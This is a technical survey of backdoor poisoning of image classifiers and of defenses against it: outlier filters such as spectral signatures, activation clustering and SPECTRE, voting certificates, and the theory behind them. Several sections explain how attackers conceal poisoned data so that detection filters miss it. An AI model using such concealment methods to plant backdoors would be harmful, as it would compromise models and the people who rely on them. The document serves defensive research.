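The researchers could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked. An attacker could exploit this by adding more poisoned images than the backdoor needs, which lowers the backdoor's measured strength, although a larger number might be easier to notice in other ways.

The local search probably worked, even though the problem is NP-hard, because an effective trigger puts an unusually large block in the table. In setting 3, however, its AUROC was only 74.4%, compared with 98.0% when the poison was known. Deleting the top 10% still restored most of the accuracy on triggered images.

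At a 1.5% poisoning rate, 750 images are poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images are clean. Accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight settings.

Computation is a larger obstacle. Each small network took about 40 seconds to train, and a full setting took about a day on 16 graphics processors. If each model took a day to train, the same procedure would need 100,000 machine-days.

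### Poison that teaches nothing about clean data

Jin and colleagues assume that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, and vice versa. They call such sets incompatible. To measure this, they train a model on a random part of one set, often a quarter or a half, and record its error on that whole set. A second set is incompatible with the first if mixing it in before drawing the random part doesn't reduce this error.

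Suppose a training set consists of clean and poisoned images, and no part of either group helps with any part of the other. Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest subset with the lowest possible error of this kind must be entirely clean or entirely poisoned, because removing incompatible images from a mixed set never increases the error. A defender could therefore remove such a subset and repeat the search on the remaining data until every image belongs to an unmixed group.

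Finding the exact subset would take far too long, so the algorithm approximates it. It trains a model on a random part of the data, keeps the images that the model fits best, and repeats with fewer images each time. After dividing the data into groups this way, it trains one model on each group. Each model votes to keep the groups on which it classifies more than half the images correctly, with more votes for models from larger groups, and the algorithm keeps the groups that win a majority. The procedure works only if most of the data is clean and training on one clean group improves accuracy on the others.

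Jin and colleagues prove that a successful backdoor can satisfy the assumption, using a linear example much like the one above. The clean points lie near (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the trigger moves them to a height of 10 or −10 while the attacker flips the label. The attack works because one line can fit both the clean and the poisoned points. But one clean example of each label is enough to classify all the clean points correctly, so adding poison cannot improve accuracy on them. Clean photographs are much harder to classify, so training on extra images with a trigger might still improve accuracy on them.

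In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs, the defense reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. It did better with less poison, succeeding in 50 of 55 scenarios when 5% of an attacked class was poisoned and in 36 of 55 when 20% was. It did worst against small pictures, such as a copyright sign, pasted onto CIFAR-10 images, where it succeeded in 12 of 24 scenarios. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed for traffic signs.

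The assumption is less likely to hold for clean-label attacks, because a model can still learn about cats from a correctly labeled cat picture with a trigger. As Jin and colleagues added clean-label poison, accuracy on clean images fell overall but rose for the poisoned class. This suggests that the theorem's strict condition, under which no part of the poison helps with any part of the clean data, did not hold. The defense still succeeded in 41 of 45 clean-label scenarios. In those scenarios, the attacker had strongly distorted the images before adding the trigger, which probably left less for a model to learn from them.

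The comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues supports this explanation. In the six settings with wrong labels or distorted images, the incompatibility defense restored more accuracy on triggered images than their strongest-feature method did. It did worse on triggered images only in settings 7 and 8, where the poison consisted of ordinary, correctly labeled images with a trigger. In setting 8, accuracy on triggered images was 71.3% with the incompatibility defense and 84.7% with the strongest-feature method. The incompatibility defense kept higher accuracy on clean images in all eight settings.

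An attacker who knows that the defender relies on incompatibility can therefore poison with useful images, but this requires more of them. At a 5% poisoning rate, undistorted clean-label images reduced accuracy on triggered images only to 71.7%, while distorted ones reduced it to 41.9% and wrongly labeled ones to between 11% and 13%.

Rare clean images can also fail the incompatibility test. If a dataset contains a few hundred cats photographed from behind, and models trained on the other images misclassify most of them, the vote will remove them as poison. The strongest-feature method might delete them too, because adding a few of these pictures to the training set would quickly improve accuracy on the remaining pictures of cats from behind.

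## Filters that look for outliers in a network's representations

An older family of filters requires training only two networks, compared with 100,000 for the strongest-feature defense. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, deletes the training images whose representations in that network are outliers, and trains again.

### Why pixels are not enough

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor by turning one pixel gray in photographs of planes and labeling them "bird". A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and any two photographs of birds differ in nearly all of them, so ordinary variation hides the one-pixel trigger. When Tran and colleagues ran their outlier filter directly on the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

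In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compared clustering raw pixels with clustering a network's representations, using images of handwritten digits. With 10% of each class poisoned, they sorted the images of each class into two clusters. Clustering the representations correctly classified 99.97% of the images as clean or poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels, which is worse than calling every image clean. With a third of each class poisoned, clustering the pixels classified 90.8% correctly.

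Training makes the network sensitive to the trigger because the trigger predicts the attacker's label. The rest of a poisoned plane image still looks like a plane, so a network that fits the label "bird" has to let the gray pixel outweigh the rest of the image. A tiny change in the input therefore causes a large change in the late layers. Chen and colleagues add that poisoned images keep some features of their original class, which the network has learned to distinguish from the attacker's class. In one of their tests, the representations of poisoned digits lay close to those of clean digits from the original classes.

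*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives this amplification in a model of feature learning that is far simpler than a deep network. The poison creates a trigger detector whose strength is proportional to the poisoning rate times the square of the distance by which the trigger moves an input. The detector's effect on a triggered input's score grows as the fourth power of that distance, so doubling the distance multiplies the effect by 16.

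### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the network's representation of each.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from every one of them.
4. Find the direction in which the centered vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centered vectors.
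5. Score each image by the square of its centered vector's component along that direction.
6. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
7. After repeating steps 2 to 6 for every label, train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

A defender who expects up to 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 deletes 225 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 2,100 of the 2,250 deleted images are clean. Newer defenses such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still use a version of the score as one component.

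The filter works if the top direction points from the clean images toward the poisoned ones, and a lemma gives a condition for this. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with one label (not of the whole training set), and let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images. Suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. If

*‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,*

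then there is a cutoff such that less than a share ε of the clean images lie farther than it from the overall average along the top direction, and less than a share ε of the poisoned images lie closer.

With 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, ε is 150/5,150, or about 2.9%. Then 6/ε is 206, whose square root is 14.4, so the two averages must be about 14 standard deviations apart. With only 15 poisoned images, they must be 45 standard deviations apart.

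The distance has to be this large because a small group adds little to the overall variance. A distance Δ between the two groups' averages adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. In the example this is about 5.8σ², whereas variation within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction, so the top direction must lie close to that line. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of the points in any distribution lie more than k standard deviations from the average. A cutoff of 6.5σ leaves less than 2.9% of either group on the wrong side.

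Under the lemma, up to 145 clean images can lie beyond the cutoff, so deleting the top 225 is guaranteed to catch only 80 of the 150 poisoned images. Deleting 300 would catch at least 146. Real data rarely come so close to Chebyshev's limit, so deleting the usual 225 should catch many more in practice. A version of the lemma for finite samples replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires far more data. For representations with 4,096 dimensions, it would take more than a million images per class, ignoring constants.

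But the filter can work with less separation than the lemma requires. Calculated from the statistics that Tran and colleagues report for two attacks, and assuming 500 poisoned images in each, the clean and poisoned averages were about four standard deviations apart for planes labeled as birds and about six for cars labeled as cats. The lemma requires eight for that number of poisoned images.

In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues planted 18 different backdoors in CIFAR-10, each once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. Before filtering, the attack success rate ranged from 74% to 99.9%. The filter deleted every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 experiments, and in the worst case it missed 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, presumably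 because too few poisoned images remained to plant the backdoor again.

The filter missed 57 images in the experiment with the weakest backdoor, which had a success rate of 74%. When the success rate was 95% or more, it missed at most four. This would be expected if the separation comes from the network learning the trigger.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to test whether the filter would flag natural variation as poison. In all eight tests, it still found every poisoned car image labeled as a pet.

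### Two clusters per class

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method also begins by training a network on the poisoned data. The defender takes the representations of one class from the last hidden layer and reduces each to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. The k-means algorithm then divides the class into two clusters. It assigns each point to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats.

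The algorithm returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender must then test whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test trains another network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If the attacker put stickers on stop signs and labeled them "speed limit", the new network should classify them as stop signs. The defender divides the number of images classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. Chen and colleagues tested poisoned and clean versions of ten classes, and the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Clean-label poison might pass this test, because its labels are correct and the new network could well predict them.

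Two other tests take less compute and don't require another network. One flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other, but some clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30. The other test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.

The clusters separated clean from poisoned examples perfectly on traffic signs and film reviews, but the poison made up between 10% and 33% of the attacked class. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less. The results are therefore little evidence of how well this works against an attacker with 2.9%.

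The size test can also fail when too much of a class is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and put all of it in one class, which then held 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. A rule that flags only small clusters flagged nothing in any of five runs. The paper did not check whether the clustering had correctly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones before the rule rejected the clusters. On chest X-rays with 28% of a class poisoned, the same method found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run, with no false alarms.

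### Correcting for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures can fail when clean images vary widely for reasons unrelated to the attack. Suppose the representations of clean birds have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis, perhaps because of differences in the background, and 1 along a second. The attacker's 150 images lie 15 units from the clean average along the second axis. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 7, but the variance along the first axis is still close to 100. The filter therefore scores images along the first axis, where the poisoned images don't stand out. The lemma doesn't apply, because with σ = 10 it requires the averages to be 143 units apart.

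*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, this shrinks the noisier axis by a factor of ten and leaves the quieter one unchanged. The poisoned axis is now the top direction, with a variance of about 7, and a distance of 15 satisfies the lemma.

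Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would make the variance 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, so no direction would stand out. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean covariance with a robust estimator of the same kind as the fast filters for robust mean estimation.

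Each class has far too few images for fast robust covariance estimation in all 4,096 dimensions of the representations, so SPECTRE keeps only the k directions with the most variation. If k is too small, SPECTRE may miss the direction of the poison, and if k is too large, the estimator must handle directions in which even clean data contain extreme values. No single k worked in every experiment, so the algorithm tries many and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score. Comparing these averages across classes also shows which class the attacker targeted, so only one class has to lose clean images. The comparison identified the right class in every test where the undefended attack succeeded on more than a third of triggered images.

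SPECTRE scores the whitened vectors with a method based on *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which gives a direction exponentially more weight the more its variance exceeds 1. This is a compromise between scoring by length, which weights all directions equally and can hide poison that stands out in only one or two, and scoring along the top direction alone, which misses poison spread over several. Against one attack with 500 poisoned images, the top-direction score missed 118 and SPECTRE's score missed none.

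Hayase and colleagues compared the three filters on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images of trucks labeled as deer. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image has one of three altered pixels, while triggered test images have all three. The periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
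|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

When an attack used 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, spectral signatures made it more successful, because the filter deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones. The same filter had removed backdoors made with 250 images in Tran and colleagues' tests, so its success evidently depends on the trigger and classes. For the clustering column, Hayase and colleagues used plain k-means and then specified which cluster the defense should delete from, so it is not quite a test of Chen and colleagues'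 method.

The robust estimator accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. With 125 single-pixel poisoned images, the same scoring found none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. In one attack with 125 periodic images, it found none with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. A lower bound therefore cannot explain why the simpler filters failed on these datasets, since a fast method succeeded on the same data at the same poisoning rate.

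### Where the guarantee stops

Tran and colleagues' lemma assumes a distance between clean and poisoned images. They offer amplification as an intuitive reason to expect this distance, but do not prove that training a deep network on poisoned data produces it.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call the missing premise the latent separability assumption. It holds if, in the trained network's representations, the poisoned and clean images with the attacker's label form separate clusters, while the images with each remaining label form a single cluster. They found such separation across a wide range of existing attacks. Amplification is one heuristic explanation. They suggest another, that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut, almost a separate task, and that nothing in training pushes it to represent poisoned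 and clean images alike.

Later theory has sharpened the lemma but still needs the assumption. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove what they describe as the first theoretical justification for filters like SPECTRE. Their theorem concerns training on data from many separate users, but they say the analysis also applies to ordinary training. The theorem assumes that clean and poisoned representations both follow Gaussian distributions and that the poisoned ones vary less. After whitening, the distance between the clean and poisoned averages must be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ε is the poisoned share and ξ, which is below 1, limits the variance of the poisoned representations. The filter then reduces the poisoned share from ε to the order of ε³, or a higher power of ε if the constant is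 larger.

This condition is much less sensitive to the amount of poison than Tran and colleagues' lemma. Reducing the number of poisoned images from 150 to 15 in 5,000 raises √log(1/ε) only from 1.9 to 2.4, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The data requirement is severe. When 150 of every 5,000 images are poisoned, the theorem requires roughly four million examples, even if the representations have only ten dimensions. It also still assumes the separation instead of proving that it occurs.

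These filters come from robust statistics, where the assumptions concern only the clean data and the attacker can put the bad points anywhere. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the known algorithms for robust mean estimation all rely on some form of stability, which requires that deleting any small share of the clean points hardly changes their mean and covariance. Filtering works because, as *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) explains, a small change to stable data cannot move the mean far without significantly changing the covariance. The filter can stop once the variance is small in every direction, because the average is then accurate even if some bad points remain.

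Unlike a robust estimate of the mean, a backdoor filter can fail by missing poisoned images that barely move the mean. Suppose the 150 poisoned images lie only three standard deviations from the average of the clean ones. They raise the variance in that direction by about a quarter and move the overall average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the filter leaves them in the training set, they still have the trigger and the wrong label, so the next network trained on it can learn the backdoor. To guarantee that a filter prevents this, one has to make an assumption that robust statistics does not need, about where the attacker's points lie.

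Training may not always place the representations of poisoned images far from those of clean ones. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the last-layer representations of each class tend to bunch tightly around the class average, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) argues that poisoned images with the attacker's label are drawn toward the same average as clean images with that label. If the collapse were complete, the two groups would have identical representations, and no filter that used only that layer could separate them. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that triggers weaken it.

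The defender could look at an earlier layer instead, but the best layer varies. Chen and colleagues got their best results from the last hidden layer. For an attack that relabels triggered images from every class, *FLARE* (2024) found that poisoned and clean images separated clearly in early and middle layers but less clearly in deeper ones. Poisoned data may also not form a group at all. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) tried activation clustering on speech models and found no apparent cluster of poisoned recordings from one attack.

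*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives a precise theory of backdoor poisoning for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, and finds similar behavior in a deep network. But a linear model has no hidden layers in which to learn representations, so the theory cannot show whether training a deep network separates poisoned representations from clean ones.

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around their filter, because an attacker who controls neither the architecture nor the training cannot set the representations directly. However, the attacker chooses some of the images and labels, which affect whether the network can use the trigger as a simple shortcut.

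## Attacks designed against the filters

An attacker who knows that the defender deletes outliers can try to choose poison that does not look like one. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this approach on linear classifiers against five filters, one at a time. These classifiers have no hidden layers, so the filters score the same features that the classifier uses. Each filter deleted the most unusual-looking 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

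The attacks got past all five filters. They raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Every older attack the researchers tried had failed against the same filters, so tests with only those attacks would have made the filters look reliable.

### What the outlier filters assumed

A nearest-neighbor filter removes examples that are far from all others, so it misses poisoned examples that lie close together. A filter based on training loss removes examples that the model fits poorly, but once the poison has changed the model, the model fits the poison well. Filters that measure the distance to a class average are harder to manipulate, because 3% of the data can't move the average far. But they keep every example within their cutoff, and poison within the cutoff was enough to cause the damage.

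Koh and colleagues prove that bunching the poisoned examples together doesn't weaken an attack on two common kinds of linear classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression. An attacker who can produce a model with some set of poisoned examples can produce the same model with the same number or fewer, placed at just two points. The theorem assumes that the filter's limits are fixed and convex, meaning that any point between two permitted points is also permitted.

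The spam classifier lost 21 points. As in the earlier attack on film reviews by Steinhardt and colleagues, a lower bound can account for only about three. The rest seems to come from the surrogate loss used in training rather than from overfitting. Overfitting was plausible because the classifier had 5,116 features and only 4,137 clean training emails, but stronger regularization, which limits overfitting, generally made the attacks more harmful when the defender filtered by distance to the class average.

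The attackers in these experiments knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or trained in a single pass over the data, the filter based on training loss greatly reduced the damage. The results also varied by dataset, and the one attack tried on handwritten 1s and 7s hardly raised the error.

### When the attacker trains the network

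Filters for deep networks depend on the network that computes the representations, and they assume that it was trained normally. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considers an attacker who trains the network in a way that violates this assumption. During training, a second network learns to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones by their representations, and the attacker penalizes the first network whenever the second succeeds.

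The trigger was a white square on 5% of the training images. For a VGG network, a standard image classifier, trained normally on CIFAR-10, filtering with spectral signatures and then retraining reduced the attack success rate to 1.5%. When the attacker had trained the network that the filter inspected, the rate was 97.3%. For activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%. Tan and Shokri even let the defender delete whichever cluster contained the larger share of poison.

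The training images were the same in both cases. A defender who trains their own network on this dataset gets the representations that normal training produces, and both filters worked on those. The attack therefore threatens someone who receives a trained network along with its data, but it doesn't show that data poisoning alone can defeat the filters.

More recent evidence also suggests that this kind of concealment fails when someone other than the attacker trains the model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested an attack that uses its own training objective to hide poisoned images. The attack succeeded on 80.84% of triggered images, but the model's accuracy on clean images was only 75.58%. When the defender trained the model with the paper's method, the attack success rate fell to 1.90% and clean accuracy rose to 90.03%. The paper attributes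 this to training without the attacker's objective, although other parts of the defense may have contributed.

### When the attacker controls only the data

Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some training images can also hide them from the filters. Their attacks target the filters' assumption that the network will rely on the trigger so heavily that poisoned images can be told apart from clean ones. Some of the triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network can't fit the training set by relying on the trigger alone. The triggers in the training images are also weaker and more varied than the one used on test images.

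They based two attacks on this idea. The blended attack overlays a faint picture on the whole image, while the patch attack adds small patterns. Each attack used 150 mislabeled images plus correctly labeled images with triggers, so the attacker controlled 300 images (0.6% of CIFAR-10) in the blended attack and 450 (0.9%) in the patch attack.

The table compares the results with those for six earlier attacks that used 150 poisoned images each. "Removed" is the share of the mislabeled images that the filter deleted, and the last two columns give the attack success rate after retraining. SCAn is another filter that looks for clusters in the representations. All figures are averages over three runs.

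| Filter | Removed, six earlier attacks | Removed, blended | Removed, patch | Success, blended | Success, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

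SPECTRE's results are the most informative. It had removed at least 96% of the poison in every earlier attack, which left the attack success rate at 7.7% or less. But against the blended attack, it deleted about 10 of the 150 mislabeled images and roughly 250 clean ones.

The other filters' failures are weaker evidence about the new attacks, because these filters had already struggled against earlier attacks with so few poisoned images. Activation clustering removed nothing in two of the six earlier attacks. After spectral signatures had filtered the data, one earlier attack still succeeded on 96.4% of triggered images.

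### What hiding costs the attacker

The correctly labeled images that hide the backdoor also teach the network to ignore the trigger. Qi and colleagues measured this effect for the blended attack by keeping the 150 mislabeled images and adding more correctly labeled ones. With no filter, the attack success rate fell from 89.0% with no added images to 56.5% with 450.

Adding the extra images still helps the attacker if the defender uses SPECTRE. Without them, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the mislabeled images and reduced the attack's success rate to 9.1%. With 150 extra images, it removed 6.9%, and the success rate was 69.0%. With 450, it removed none, but the success rate after retraining was only 62.8%. Beyond a certain point, adding more images to conceal the attack doesn't make it more successful, and the attacker has to control more images.

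Concealment weakened the patch attack much less than it weakened the blended attack. Without a filter, the concealed patch attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary patch attack with the same number of mislabeled images. An attacker may therefore be able to avoid most of the blended attack's trade-off between stealth and strength by using a different trigger.

The filters also found far more of the poison when Qi and colleagues increased the mislabeled images to 1,000 and the correctly labeled ones in proportion. With that many examples, the network apparently learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labeled images. But using fewer images does not by itself hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE still found 84% of the mislabeled images in a standard blended attack that used only 50.

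### Whether a lower bound explains the failures

If these attacks succeeded for the reason given in the proofs, the poisoned training set would contain too little information to identify the poison. Qi and colleagues checked for such information by using the true list of poisoned images to fit a linear separator between the representations of poisoned and clean images. The two groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks.

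This test isn't conclusive. The researchers fitted the separator to the same images they then measured, so some of the difference may come from overfitting. A defender also doesn't have the list. The test suggests the representations still contain some information about the poison, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract it without labels.

The result with 1,000 mislabeled images is stronger evidence against a bound. In the Kearns–Li argument, extra mislabeled copies only make the false labeling look more plausible. Here, extra mislabeled images helped the filters, which would be strange if the attack worked by making two explanations fit the data equally well.

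These experiments also tested only four filters, all of which look for separation in a network's representations. Even if the poisoned and clean representations had been identical, the poisoned images would still have contained repeated pieces of the same trigger, which another method might detect.

The indistinguishability argument by Khaddaj and colleagues fits the failures better. An effective backdoor doesn't need poisoned images to form a separate group, so an attacker can break the assumption that they do. Qi and colleagues did this by putting the trigger on correctly labeled images from many classes, which makes it act more like an ordinary feature, such as a hat that may appear on a cat or a dog.

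But this argument doesn't predict how many images an attacker needs, and it is weak when the trigger has no believable natural origin, such as faint pieces of the same picture in hundreds of unrelated photographs. The failures show only that the filters' assumption was false for these attacks, not that every possible defense must fail.

### A theory of effective but faint backdoors

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* gives a theory closer to these failures, because it derives when a backdoor works while one of its traces remains faint. The theory uses kernel ridge regression, which the paper treats as an exact model of very wide networks. This method scores a new input by its weighted similarity to the training examples.

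Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples, and a triggered test input lies at a distance r from them. Similarity between inputs fades over a distance ℓ. If the poison dominates the score near the trigger, it changes the score of the triggered input by

*Δf = e^(−r²/2ℓ²) · m/(c + m),*

where c is the strength of the regularization times the number of training examples. The poison also makes the score change more steeply as the input changes. This creates a spike in the curvature of the model's loss, of size

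*(r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)².*

A defender can see the spike only if it is larger than the curvature that clean data produce.

For example, let ℓ = 1, c = 50 and m = 150. If the triggered input is at distance 1 from the poison, its score changes by about 0.45 and the spike is about 0.21. At distance 0.1, the score changes by about 0.75 but the spike is about 0.006. If the curvature from clean data is 0.05, only the weaker backdoor is visible.

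The score is like a hill centered on the poisoned examples. A triggered input near the top gets a high score, but the slope there is almost zero. A linear model's score has no peak because its slope is constant, so the theory predicts no range in which a backdoor is effective but invisible.

The formulas also suggest why poisoning only a few examples helps the attacker. While m is much smaller than c, halving m halves the change in the score but cuts the spike to a quarter. This is consistent with the finding that Qi and colleagues' attacks became easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images. In the paper's own experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, attacks also became effective at lower poisoning rates than it took to make the trigger visible in the curvature.

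The theory only partly matches the broken filters. It concerns curvature with respect to the input, while the filters rely on how representations vary. It also assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster, whereas Qi and colleagues deliberately varied theirs. In the theory paper, "provably spectrally undetectable" means that this curvature signal vanishes. Other methods might still find the poison, so the result is not a lower bound on all defenses.

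The same theory suggests a defense that penalizes the model during training for being too sensitive to its inputs. The penalty makes the model worse at fitting the poison, but also worse at fitting clean data. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* tested this on deep networks with a 2% poisoning rate. In these tests, the attacker inserted triggers through the training pipeline instead of through a fixed dataset.

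| Strength of penalty | Training passes | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

Raising the penalty from 10,000 to 100,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points but also brought back most of the backdoor. This resembles Manoj and Blum's earlier result that a learner with limited capacity can fail to learn a backdoor, although a deep network has no clear point at which it loses the backdoor and keeps everything else.

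### How researchers test newer defenses

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They found that researchers almost never test a defense against an attacker who knows how the defense works, and that they test the vast majority of defenses only against dirty-label attacks.

The datasets are also easy. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. When Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on 16 defenses, the results varied substantially with the setup. They assumed the defender has a clean dataset, an assumption they describe as standard in this literature. A defender with only a suspect training set may therefore do worse than published results suggest.

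Since 2024, several defenses have been tested against Qi and colleagues' attacks or variants of them. *FLARE*, which combines signals from all of a network's hidden layers, detected 92.10% of the poisoned images in the patch attack and wrongly flagged 1.05% of clean images. However, the poisoning rate was 10%, and Qi and colleagues had already found that their attacks became easier to detect at a much lower rate. At 10%, CIFAR-10 would contain 5,000 poisoned images, and about 400 would remain after filtering. The original patch attack used only 450, so the remaining images might still be enough to plant the backdoor.

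*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model already trained on other data to match images with text, to judge whether each training image fits its label. The paper tests this defense against an attack that applies the ideas behind the blended attack to a different trigger, at a 5% poisoning rate. The defense caught most images with a strong trigger but missed many with a weak one. The paper argues that the missed images have little poisoning effect. This seems plausible for a single image, but many weak examples together might still plant a backdoor.

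*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) trains directly on poisoned data without a clean dataset. It was tested on four datasets against both of Qi and colleagues' attacks and an older one. According to the paper, it performed more consistently than seven other defenses, some of which stopped the attacks but lost accuracy on clean images. *BAN* (2024) checks whether a trained model has a backdoor by adding noise to its neurons. The paper reports success against the blended attack where other methods failed. A defender using BAN would learn that the model is compromised, but not which training images to delete.

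A defense that stops an existing attack may still fail against one designed for it. Qi and colleagues designed their attacks for filters that rely on poisoned and clean examples having separate representations. *TED-LaST* (2025) still uses representations but looks for subtler differences, to catch attacks that suppress this separation. Qi and colleagues' attacks aren't adaptive against a defense that relies on something else, such as a model's response to noise, so their failure doesn't show whether an attacker who knew about that defense could break it.

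*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a detector that relies on the assumption that a network represents a backdoor separately from the ordinary features of the attacker's class. The paper tests the detector against the blended attack and a new attack aimed at this assumption, whose trigger is made from ordinary features of that class. The new attack also directly tests the claim that planted and natural features can be impossible to tell apart.

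## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

In a voting defense, the defender trains many models on separate parts of the data, so that each poisoned example reaches only one model, and uses their most common answer as the prediction. Unlike filters, voting defenses do not try to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Voting yields a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. The drawback is that each model has much less data to learn from.

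### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they believe is the first certificate of this kind against attackers who can add or remove any training examples they like. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training example with a fixed formula, called a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. The remainder after dividing this number by k determines which of k parts the example goes into.
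2. Train one network on each part.
3. Classify a new input with all k networks and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the defender put the first 200 images in one part and the next 200 in another, inserting one image at the start would push an image across every boundary, which could change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images within each part and fix the random seeds.

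Adding or removing one example then changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. A winner with a lead of g votes therefore still wins after up to ⌊g/2⌋ additions or removals (half of g, rounded down), or one fewer if g is even and the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose k is 250, and 151 networks classify a photograph as a dog, 60 as a cat and 39 as other things. The lead is 91, so the certificate is 45. After 45 changes, "dog" still wins by at least 106 to 105, but a 46th change could reverse the result.

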